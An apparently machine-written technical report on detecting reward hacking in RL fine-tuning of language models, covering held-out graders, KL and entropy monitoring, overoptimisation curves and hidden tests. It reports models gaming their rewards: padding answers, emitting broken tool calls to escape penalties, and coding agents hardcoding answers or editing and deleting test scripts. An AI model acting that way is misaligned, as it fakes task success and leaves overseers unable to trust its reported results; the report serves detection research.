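# Detecting reward hacking during RL fine-tuning with held-out validation and output-diversity statistics

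## Reward hacking and what a training run lets you observe

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on example instructions and answers, which is called instruction tuning. In the RL stage, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that instruction tuning pushes the model towards particular next words, while RL grades the whole response and so indicates which responses are better without prescribing one.

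If the reward score measures the wrong thing, even slightly, training can raise it for hundreds of steps while the quality of the answers stays flat or falls. This is called reward hacking. To catch it during the run, a team has only a handful of numbers and some sampled text.

### One training step

The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *starting model* is that model before RL. In each training step, the policy samples several responses, or *rollouts*, to each prompt in a batch. The scorer assigns every rollout a number, the *training reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The training program periodically saves a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, which the team can evaluate separately or return to if the run goes wrong.

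*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model, gives typical sizes for a training step. Each step in the first RL stage used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one).

Two algorithms appear often in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict the reward, reinforces outputs that score above that prediction, and limits how much one update can change the policy's output probabilities. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the second network and compares each rollout's reward with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

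The training reward can come from several kinds of scorer:

- a reward model, which is a neural network that has learned from pairs of responses which one people preferred;
- a judge model, a general-purpose language model with instructions to grade;
- a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular prompt, which a judge model marks one by one, so that the reward is the weighted share of criteria met;
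- a program, such as a set of unit tests for code or a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem.

DeepSeek used programs to score mathematics, code and logic tasks, and reward models to score helpfulness and safety. It did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found such models prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training reward by exploiting its flaws, without the intended improvement. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put this formally. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the reward that training uses. The *proxy gap* is

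$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y),$$

and hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards responses with high $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ degrades. Their definition asks for actual damage. The looser one here also covers a run in which quality merely stalls, which is often how the damage begins. Nobody can observe $r^*$ directly, so a team substitutes a *reference score*: a separate measure of the intended quality that training never optimises.

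*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Scale AI that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, graded responses against rubrics to produce the training reward. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses against the same rubrics to produce a reference score, which counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. On 300 test prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then flattened. Among the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous evaluation, the share rejected by the whole panel rose from 39% to 65% over the run. The policy's answers were receiving credit when they met only half of a two-part criterion, left the required claim unstated, or stayed on topic without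 making the required point.

The comparison run makes this persuasive. It used the same settings but a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel majority on 92% of medical criteria, against 83% for GPT-4o-mini. The rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The result still calls for caution because the team had the resources for only one training seed per configuration, and because the panel also consists of language models, so it would miss any flaw it shares with the training judge.

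An exploit can be rare at the start of training and still be reinforced. *Kevin* (2025), on training models to write fast GPU programs, describes small models that copied the reference implementation instead of writing their own. When every honest attempt at a prompt fails, the copies are the only rollouts with a positive reward. GRPO commonly subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in 16 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the copy receives a weight of about +3.9 and each honest failure about −0.26. Each successful exploit pushes the policy more strongly towards that behavior when exploits are rarer in the group.

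The exploits a policy finds depend on the scorer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the explicit rule-gaming of programmatic rewards with the flattery, self-praise and wordiness that judge models let through. This affects detection because wordiness shows up in text statistics, but a tampered test file may not.

### Three things that look similar

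Several other developments can make the training metrics look worrying. Two comparisons distinguish most of them. One uses the training scorer's scores on *held-out prompts* (prompts never used in training), and the other uses the reference scores on those same prompts.

| | Training reward | Training scorer, held-out prompts | Reference score, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | rises | usually rises | flat or falls |
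| Overfitting to training prompts | rises | flat or falls | flat or falls |
| Optimisation collapse | falls | falls | falls |
| Harmless narrowing of style | holds or rises | holds or rises | holds or rises |

Overfitting means that the policy improves on the prompts it trains on but not on others. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimisation, his term for the gradual kind of reward hacking. In overfitting, the training and held-out curves measure the same task on different data, whereas in over-optimisation the policy does improve on the measured objective, but that objective is wrong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports training a mathematics model for 20 passes over one set of competition problems. After the fifth pass, the success rate on training problems climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on validation problems stayed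 around 72%. This looks like overfitting, because answer-matching in mathematics nearly coincides with the true objective and leaves little to exploit, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code*.

Agreement between training and validation reward is no evidence against reward hacking when both come from the same reward function. An exploit that raises the score on training prompts will usually raise it on new ones too, as it did in the Scale AI run. *DeltaMem* (2026), which trains a model to manage an assistant's memory, reports that validation reward tracked training reward closely and concludes that the policy generalised without overfitting. That conclusion is reasonable, but the policy could still have been hacking the reward.

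Optimisation collapse is a breakdown of the learning process, which *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes as a sharp decline in both training reward and validation accuracy. One commonly suspected cause is a mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that computes updates, which can assign different probabilities to the same token. In runs that *LongCat-Next* (2026) analyses, a few tokens, sometimes only one, could trigger the failure. The rollout software gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the update software gave it as little as 0.01. The policy's uncertainty then rose sharply, the updates grew very large, and the reward eventually fell. The fall in reward distinguishes collapse from reward hacking, but before it happens, a team that watches only the policy's uncertainty could confuse the two.

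Developers can also make responses more uniform on purpose. DeepSeek's model mixed languages in its reasoning, so the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a smaller test model, this reward slightly lowered accuracy on a coding benchmark, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability. A loss of variety, even with a small drop on one benchmark, therefore does not prove reward hacking.

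The boundary between reward hacking and a harmless change in style is not always sharp. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality had scored answers with those words higher than comparable answers without them. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality. A single mention was harmless, and no drop in an evaluation or jump in a training metric pointed to the cause. Users and employees noticed the words instead. Training had amplified a flaw in the reward, but whether the result counts as harmless depends on what the developers wanted from the style, which training curves don't show.

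Before diagnosing any of these, a team should rule out a bug. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's catalogue of failed runs, describes a case where the training and evaluation code wrapped the prompt in different markup. Training reward rose and evaluation scores fell, as in reward hacking. A high rate of format errors in evaluation, with none in training, revealed the bug.

### What a team can log at each checkpoint

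Seven things are available, at very different prices:

- The training reward, averaged over rollouts, costs nothing extra.
- The reference score needs fresh rollouts on held-out prompts and a second round of grading. Mahmoud and colleagues computed it every 25 steps, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of a countermeasure to reward hacking, every 20.
- Response length, in tokens, is also free.
- KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's.
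- Policy entropy is the average uncertainty of the policy's next-token distribution.
- Diversity statistics count repetition in the text, for example with the unique bigram ratio, the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct.
- The text itself costs reading time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests reading the 20 highest-reward responses and asking what pattern they share.

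Signals that are easy to measure, such as response length, are ambiguous. In the Scale AI runs, responses grew much longer and contained more incorrect claims. The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model, also grew steadily longer, but its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

KL divergence and entropy need exact definitions. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the KL divergence on a prompt $x$ is

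$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)\big].$$

To estimate it, a program takes each rollout, sums the difference in log-probability over its tokens, and averages over rollouts. Some tools divide by the number of tokens, so figures from different tools may not be comparable. The entropy at token position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

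where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The logged value is the average over positions.

Entropy and KL divergence from the starting model can change independently. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, to which the starting model gives probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.33 nats. If training swaps the probabilities, the less likely token becomes the more likely one and the KL divergence reaches 1.76, but entropy stays at 0.33. If training instead moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the policy loses most of its variety and entropy drops to 0.06, but the KL divergence is only 0.07.

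Many runs subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near a reference model. Verma describes what happens when that penalty is too weak: reward rises, KL climbs without bound, and a held-out evaluation falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The reference model may also change during a run. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, and KL measured against a moving reference drops at each replacement. Monitoring should therefore measure KL against the starting model.

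Entropy can rise or fall when training goes wrong. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) notes that it also often declines over ordinary training, and that both collapses and surges accompany the software mismatch behind many breakdowns. Diversity statistics can show problems that scores for single responses miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a policy that converges on a small region of good answers. Reward improves, KL settles, and every output grades well, while the loss of diversity appears only in measures taken across outputs.

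### Why the training reward alone cannot reveal reward hacking

Rearranging the definition of the proxy gap gives $\tilde r = r^* - \Delta$. The log contains only the average of $\tilde r$, which can rise because quality $r^*$ rose or because the gap $\Delta$ fell, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

Khalifa and colleagues built an environment in which the policy earns a reward of 1 if a test file passes. The policy can solve an arithmetic puzzle or rewrite the test so that it always passes, and the logged reward is 1 either way. The researchers could count the hacks only because they had a second, exact check of the arithmetic that they kept out of training.

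In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the shape of the training judge's score curve could not have helped a team pick out the two bad runs either. The score peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it in all four, including the two runs with the strong judge, where the reference score was also at its best near the end.

Sometimes a model raises its average reward by getting its failures excluded from the average. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model at the software company Cursor whose training pipeline discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so escaped the penalty. Suppose it attempts 100 tasks, succeeds on 60 for a reward of +1 each and fails on 40 for −1 each. The mean reward is 0.20. If it breaks the call on 30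 of the 40 failures, 70 examples remain and the mean rises to (60 − 10)/70, or 0.71, although the model still solves only 60 tasks. The Cursor team writes that in simulated training, a model that cheats "simply posts a higher score".

Detecting reward hacking therefore requires information from outside the training reward. The reference score is the most direct source, but it costs money and is only measured at intervals. Length, KL divergence, entropy and diversity cost almost nothing to track, but they also change in healthy runs. It is still unclear which of these signals changes early and reliably enough for a team to act on it.

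## Holding out prompts and holding out the grader

A team can keep two things out of training: some of the prompts, and a second grader. Held-out prompts are the familiar precaution, and they catch a policy that has memorised its training problems. They usually miss reward hacking. The argument for holding out a grader as well runs as follows:

1. A policy that hacks its reward exploits a flaw in the training grader (the scorer that produces the training reward), such as full credit for half-met criteria.
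2. The flaw is in the grader, so it also distorts the scores of responses to prompts the policy has never seen.
3. The training grader's average score on held-out prompts therefore rises along with the hacking.
4. A grader without the flaw gives the exploit no credit. Its score stays flat or falls on the same responses, and a gap opens between the two graders.

There is good evidence that exploits carry over to new prompts. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one policy to reply to counselling patients and another to write short stories, each against a reward model of human preferences. On held-out prompts, the share of counselling replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the story-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

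The exception is a flaw in a single prompt. If one training question has a wrong reference answer, the policy can learn to give that answer, which earns no reward on other questions. Reward would then be higher on training prompts than on held-out prompts, even when the training grader scores both. This looks like overfitting in the curves, and a team can fix it by correcting the reference answer.

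A held-out grader still needs held-out prompts. When both graders score the same new responses, overfitting lowers both scores, and a gap between the scores can come only from disagreement between the graders. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, both graders also used the same rubrics, so any gap came only from differences between the judges.

### What a hosted validation curve measures

A validation curve can look like independent evidence when it isn't. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is the guide to a service that trains the company's o4-mini model on customers' own tasks. The customer uploads a training file and a validation file, and defines one or more graders. Those graders score both files, and the platform reports the averages as `train_reward_mean` and `valid_reward_mean`. The validation curve therefore combines new prompts with the training grader. (OpenAI is winding the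 service down. It has closed it to new users, and existing users can create jobs only for the coming months.)

Such a curve can show whether the policy's gains extend to new prompts, and can reveal a collapse. It is also steadier than the training curve, whose prompts change at every step. But it can't separate better answers from better exploitation of the grader. OpenAI warns in the guide that a model with a good validation score may have overfitted or learned to hack the grader, and advises customers to inspect its outputs.

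The platform saves a checkpoint at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest validation score (`valid_reward_mean`). In a hacked run, these tend to be late checkpoints, so a better one from the middle of the run may have been deleted by the time the team notices the problem.

Customers can still use a second grader of their choice by pausing a job, which produces a usable checkpoint, evaluating that checkpoint on a separate test set, and then resuming training. When the reward combines several graders, the service also plots each one's score separately, though none of these scores is held out because they all feed the training reward. In OpenAI's example, half the reward comes from an exact match on a yes/no/needs-review field and half from GPT-4o's rating of a written explanation. If the match rate stays at 0.60 while the explanation score climbs from 0.50 to 0.90, the combined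 reward rises from 0.55 to 0.75, and the separate curves show that all of the gain came from the more subjective grader. The explanations may really have improved, but this pattern is a reason to read some of them.

The size of the validation set also matters. OpenAI's sample log entry shows a validation mean of 0.675. It lists 4,820 grader tokens in total and an average of 241 per response, so the mean is based on 20 responses. When scores range from 0 to 1, a mean of so few can easily be off by 0.1.

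### How the reference score rises and then falls

People are the obvious held-out graders. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. Human raters preferred these summaries to those of models optimised for ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. But human comparisons are expensive, and a team that wants to plot human preference over the course of training needs them at many checkpoints.

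A cheaper substitute is a second reward model. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models for RL. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. This comparison catches exploits that depend on quirks of one half of the data, but it misses any bias the two halves share, such as a tendency among raters to choose the longer answer.

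Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve by replacing the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, and optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. In this report's terms, the proxy gives the training reward and the gold model gives the reference score.

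They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ has a known KL divergence from the starting model, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's score set to zero, the gold scores followed these curves:

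$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$. For RL the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Substituting these values back gives the height of each peak.

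| | Best-of-$n$ | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | $d = a/2b$ | $d = e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Height of the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Return to the starting score | $d = a/b$ | $d = e^{a/b}$ |
| Peak for $a=1$, $b=0.5$ | $d=1$, KL 1.0, score 0.50 | $d=2.72$, KL 7.4, score 1.36 |
| Return for $a=1$, $b=0.5$ | $d=2$, KL 4.0 | $d=7.39$, KL 54.6 |
| Peak for $a=1$, $b=0.6$ | $d=0.83$, KL 0.7, score 0.42 | $d=1.95$, KL 3.8, score 1.17 |

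(One caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum best-of-$n$ score, but that is the position of the peak.) Raising $b$ by a fifth cuts the KL divergence at the RL peak roughly in half, from 7.4 to 3.8, so a KL limit taken from another project is a poor guide to when quality will start to fall. The columns don't show that RL does better, because the numbers are illustrations and the coefficients are fitted separately for each method.

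Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results well up to $n = 60{,}000$. The RL formula has a known defect near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, which puts the peak later and higher. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is a drawback because it is the only curve that every team has.

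In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so its effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Later work supports the general shape of Gao's curves but differs on the details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's comparisons supply the reference score. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and finds that performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons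 behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget. Under this formula, performance levels off as $K$ increases, rather than eventually falling as it does under Gao's. In both cases, the point at which gains stop depends on the reward model. Under the newer formula, more data raises that point only slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5.

### Gains that did not transfer

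The gold model was an artificial reference, and the policies were small GPT-3 models. The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues are closer to current practice. Besides their panel of three frontier models, they tested checkpoints on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4.1 graded those answers, so the prompts, rubrics and judge were all new to the policy.

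| Training step | Panel score, weak training judge | HealthBench, weak training judge | HealthBench, strong training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost 19% of its gain according to the paper's table, or a quarter according to its text. The panel's score peaked later, between steps 250 and 350. Both scores indicate that quality stopped improving, but their peaks are at least 50 steps apart.

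The science runs had the same problem from the start. At the first measurement, the panel unanimously rejected 63% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 75%. These are low estimates because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. More capable policies had the problem too. In medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the rejected share rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter policy.

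Testing the judge before training would have given little warning. On answers from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. During the run, the panel rejected 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria. These figures are not directly comparable, since the second covers only newly credited criteria. But an increase in errors makes sense, because training reinforces whichever responses score well, including those the judge scores wrongly, so errors make up a growing part of what the policy learns.

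### Graders that share a flaw

The most doubtful premise is that the held-out grader lacks the training grader's flaw. Suppose that over a run, true quality falls by 0.05 while answers get longer, and that the extra length adds 0.30 to the training score and 0.10 to the held-out score. The training score then rises by 0.25 and the held-out score by 0.05. There is now a gap between the two, but a team that stops only when the held-out score falls would keep training. If both graders rewarded length equally, there would be no gap.

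Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one limitation of their design, and one of their examples shows it. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model scored "A sponge" 0.48 and a sentence about potholes 0.55, while the proxy scored them 0.23 and 0.95. Both models preferred the wrong answer, though the proxy's preference was much stronger.

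Language-model judges also tend to make the same kinds of errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the error. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly identical. Overall, 36% of the errors gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound criterion, 35% gave credit for something the answer only implied, and 29% accepted too loose a match. The count includes only errors the panel caught, so if the panel is prone to milder versions of the same errors, the count misses those.

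Comparing the judges with medical and science experts adds to the doubt. The researchers measured agreement with the experts' pass and fail labels using macro-F1, which averages accuracy on the two labels and runs from 0 to 100. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 on medical answers and 80.1 on science, so the panel was hardly closer to the experts. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. It's therefore unclear whether the panel or the strong judge is right when they disagree. The test also used answers from GPT-4 models, which no one had optimised against any of these judges.

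It is best to choose held-out graders that differ in kind from the training grader. A different model with the same instructions is a weak substitute, as the strong-judge medical run shows. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the trained policy and its starting model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised scores for completeness by 1.07 points and lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

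The rubrics were probably the cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over the run, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind of criterion and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Overall quality dropped by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and by 0.95 with a stronger one. A stronger judge could not eliminate the drop because even a judge that applies such a rubric perfectly will reward padding.

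The rubric-free judges had their own bias, because they were instructed to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long list containing several mistakes. Some of the swing against the trained policy's long answers must come from those instructions. On HealthBench, by contrast, the same policy's score rose until step 350 and then held. HealthBench also adds up rubric criteria, with 76% of the weight on things an answer should contain, so it may share the flaw of the training rubrics. Alternatively, the rubric-free judges may have been too harsh. On HealthBench prompts they still favored the starting model overall, but by only 0.24 points. Human readers could settle the matter, but these comparisons did not include any.

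Human ratings are therefore worth paying for at a few checkpoints, even when a judge model supplies the rest of the curve. Where a program can check the result, running the code or recomputing the answer avoids relying on a judge's preferences. For open-ended writing, a judge that isn't given the rubric at least has different weaknesses from one that is. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* injects known biases into a judge, so an unmodified copy is free of those biases by construction, but outside such experiments no one has a full list of a judge's flaws.

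### External benchmarks as the held-out grader

Baldo and colleagues estimate true quality with an external benchmark. If the benchmark score falls while the reward model's score rises, they treat it as the sign of reward hacking. In the counselling run, the score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 after 200 steps. In the story-writing run, the score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The reward model's score kept rising in both runs.

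How clearly a benchmark shows a decline depends on which qualities it measures. MindEval averages five qualities, and that average fell by 0.30 between the peak and the last part of the counselling run. Half of the fall came from one quality, communication problems specific to AI, which dropped by 0.77. Clinical accuracy and competence dropped by only 0.12. On a benchmark of the other four qualities, the fall would have been about 0.19, which a team could more easily have taken for noise.

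Waiting for the panel's score to fall before stopping is also a strict rule, and it misses long plateaus. In the weak-judge medical run, the score was almost the same at step 350 as at step 250, so a team that waited for a clear decline would have trained for those 100 steps with little or no gain in that score.

Baldo and colleagues also tested a countermeasure. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 rollouts with their rewards, looked for undesirable habits among the better-rewarded ones, and could add a penalty for such a habit to the training reward. The penalised policies had lower final reward-model scores than the unpenalised ones (0.92 against 1.00 for counselling, 10.93 against 12.19 for stories) but higher benchmark scores (3.80 against 3.37, and 60.5 against 54.8). A team choosing between the runs by reward-model score would have picked the worse policy both times.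 The penalties themselves can't serve as a held-out measure, because the policy trains against them once they enter the reward.

### Without a second grader

Teams that train on rubrics can compute a diagnostic from the policy alone. Mahmoud and colleagues call it the self-internalization gap, and it compares the policy's normal answers with what it would write if it could see the rubric. For each of 300 held-out prompts, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled 10 responses. The policy then assigned a log-probability to each response twice, once with the rubric in view ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$) and once with only the prompt ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$), averaged over tokens. For $N$ prompts with $K$ responses $o_{ij}$ each, the gap is

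$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\big].$$

If the average log-probability per token is −1.10 without the rubric and −0.80 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.30. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, $\Delta$ moves towards zero. This is meaningful only if the target is good and stable, which it was. Given the medical rubric, even the starting model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the highest score that the weak-judge run reached without the rubric.

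In all four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more. With the weak judges, $\Delta$ stopped improving mid-run while the training reward kept climbing. In the three weak-judge medical runs, one for each policy size, the checkpoint with the best $\Delta$ scored at most 0.13% below the panel's best score. The checkpoint chosen by training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below it. Both gaps are small, so $\Delta$ was mainly useful for deciding when to stop training.

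This diagnostic can't detect a bad rubric because it measures progress towards the answers the policy would give if it were shown the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the diagnostic kept improving while judges working without a rubric preferred the starting model.

Evaluator Stress Tests don't need a rubric. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, start from the idea that a good answer should keep its score when only its layout changes. The test reuses the training judge:

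1. Take a response $y$ and its score $s(y)$.
2. Make five format variants, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, while keeping the length within 5%.
3. Make five content variants by paraphrasing or extracting the key information, while keeping the format.
4. Discard variants that fail automatic checks of whether the meaning survived.
5. Score the rest, and compute $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$, which is $s(y)$ minus the average score of the format variants, and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$, the same for the content variants.
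6. Flag the response if $G = \Delta_{\text{fmt}} / (\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon)$ exceeds a threshold, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that guards against division by zero.

The researchers tuned the threshold on human-labelled examples and found that 0.6 worked best. Suppose a response scores 8.0, its format variants average 6.5 and its content variants average 7.5. Then $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1.5, $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is 0.5 and $G$ is 0.75, which is above 0.6, so the test flags the response.

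When a content variant scores higher than the original, $G$ falls outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues give for it. In their own example of gaming, $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is 0.31 and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is −0.12, so $G$ is about 1.6. The content variants are also an odd comparison, because a faithful paraphrase has the same content as the original. A sound judge should barely change its score, so $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ can be close to zero for an honest answer too.

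For language models, the paper reports results on 1,200 labelled examples, about 17% of which involved gaming. Precision was 74.2% (the share of flagged responses that people also labelled as gaming), and recall was 78.6% (the share of gamed responses that the detector flagged). At those rates, if 171 of 1,000 responses were gamed, the detector would catch about 134 of them and miss 37. It would also flag about 47 responses that were not gamed.

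These figures are probably a little high, since they match the best of the paper's eight combinations of task and judge. The average over all eight is about 72% precision and 76% recall. The figures also come from three detectors combined, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. That detector triggered in the summarisation runs, where the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61, and the paper reports a median warning of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline. A team without a second source of ratings could not run this detector. On format gaming alone, the perturbation test reached 78.4% precision and 72.1% recall.

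The paper's 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes from game-playing and simulated-robot agents should not count as support for the method. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported identical figures for six detectors, none of which was a perturbation test.

A stress test only covers the features that someone thought to perturb. For example, turning paragraphs into bullet points may show that a judge scores bullet points too highly, but it will not show that the judge gives credit for half-met criteria, because every variant leaves the same half unmet.

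## Held-out tests and exploit counts in automatically checked tasks

In coding and mathematics, the reward often comes from a program. Such a program does not reward answers for being long or flattering, but it checks only what its developers wrote it to check. If it tests a function on three inputs, a function that returns the right output for those three will pass, even if it would fail on a fourth.

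More detailed logs don't solve this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on such tasks) considers a monitor that has every prompt, response, pass/fail label and gradient from a run. The paper argues that this record gives no advantage in detecting reward hacking unless some information about correctness comes from outside the training checker. Program-checked tasks therefore need a held-out grader just as open-ended ones do, but here it can be cheap. There are three common forms:

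- *Hidden tests* are extra tests of the same tasks that never affect the reward.
- A *closed-loophole evaluation* removes a known way to cheat and measures how many held-out tasks the policy still solves.
- An *exploit count* is the share of rollouts that use a known exploit.

Only hidden tests can reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of.

### Hidden tests

The visible tests are the ones that determine the reward. If a solution passes all of them but fails a hidden test, something is wrong with it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how often the cause is reward hacking. They gave coding agents 154 hard competition problems, each in a folder with a test script and test cases that the agent could read and edit, and held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. The tests for nine problems were faulty or rejected some valid answers, so the table covers the other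 145. Three agents attempted each problem once: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all running models from 2025. The counts are converted from the paper's percentages.

| Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hardcoded answers or edited tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
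| Deleted the test script | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A heuristic here is a shortcut that passes many test cases without solving the problem, such as handling small inputs correctly and returning 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behavior but not as blatant reward hacking.

The visible and hidden tests gave different results on only 9 of the 435 attempts, and 4 of those 9 were honest. Three of the honest solutions were too slow and one missed an edge case. All four failed exactly one hidden test, so the number of hidden tests failed may help separate honest mistakes from hardcoding.

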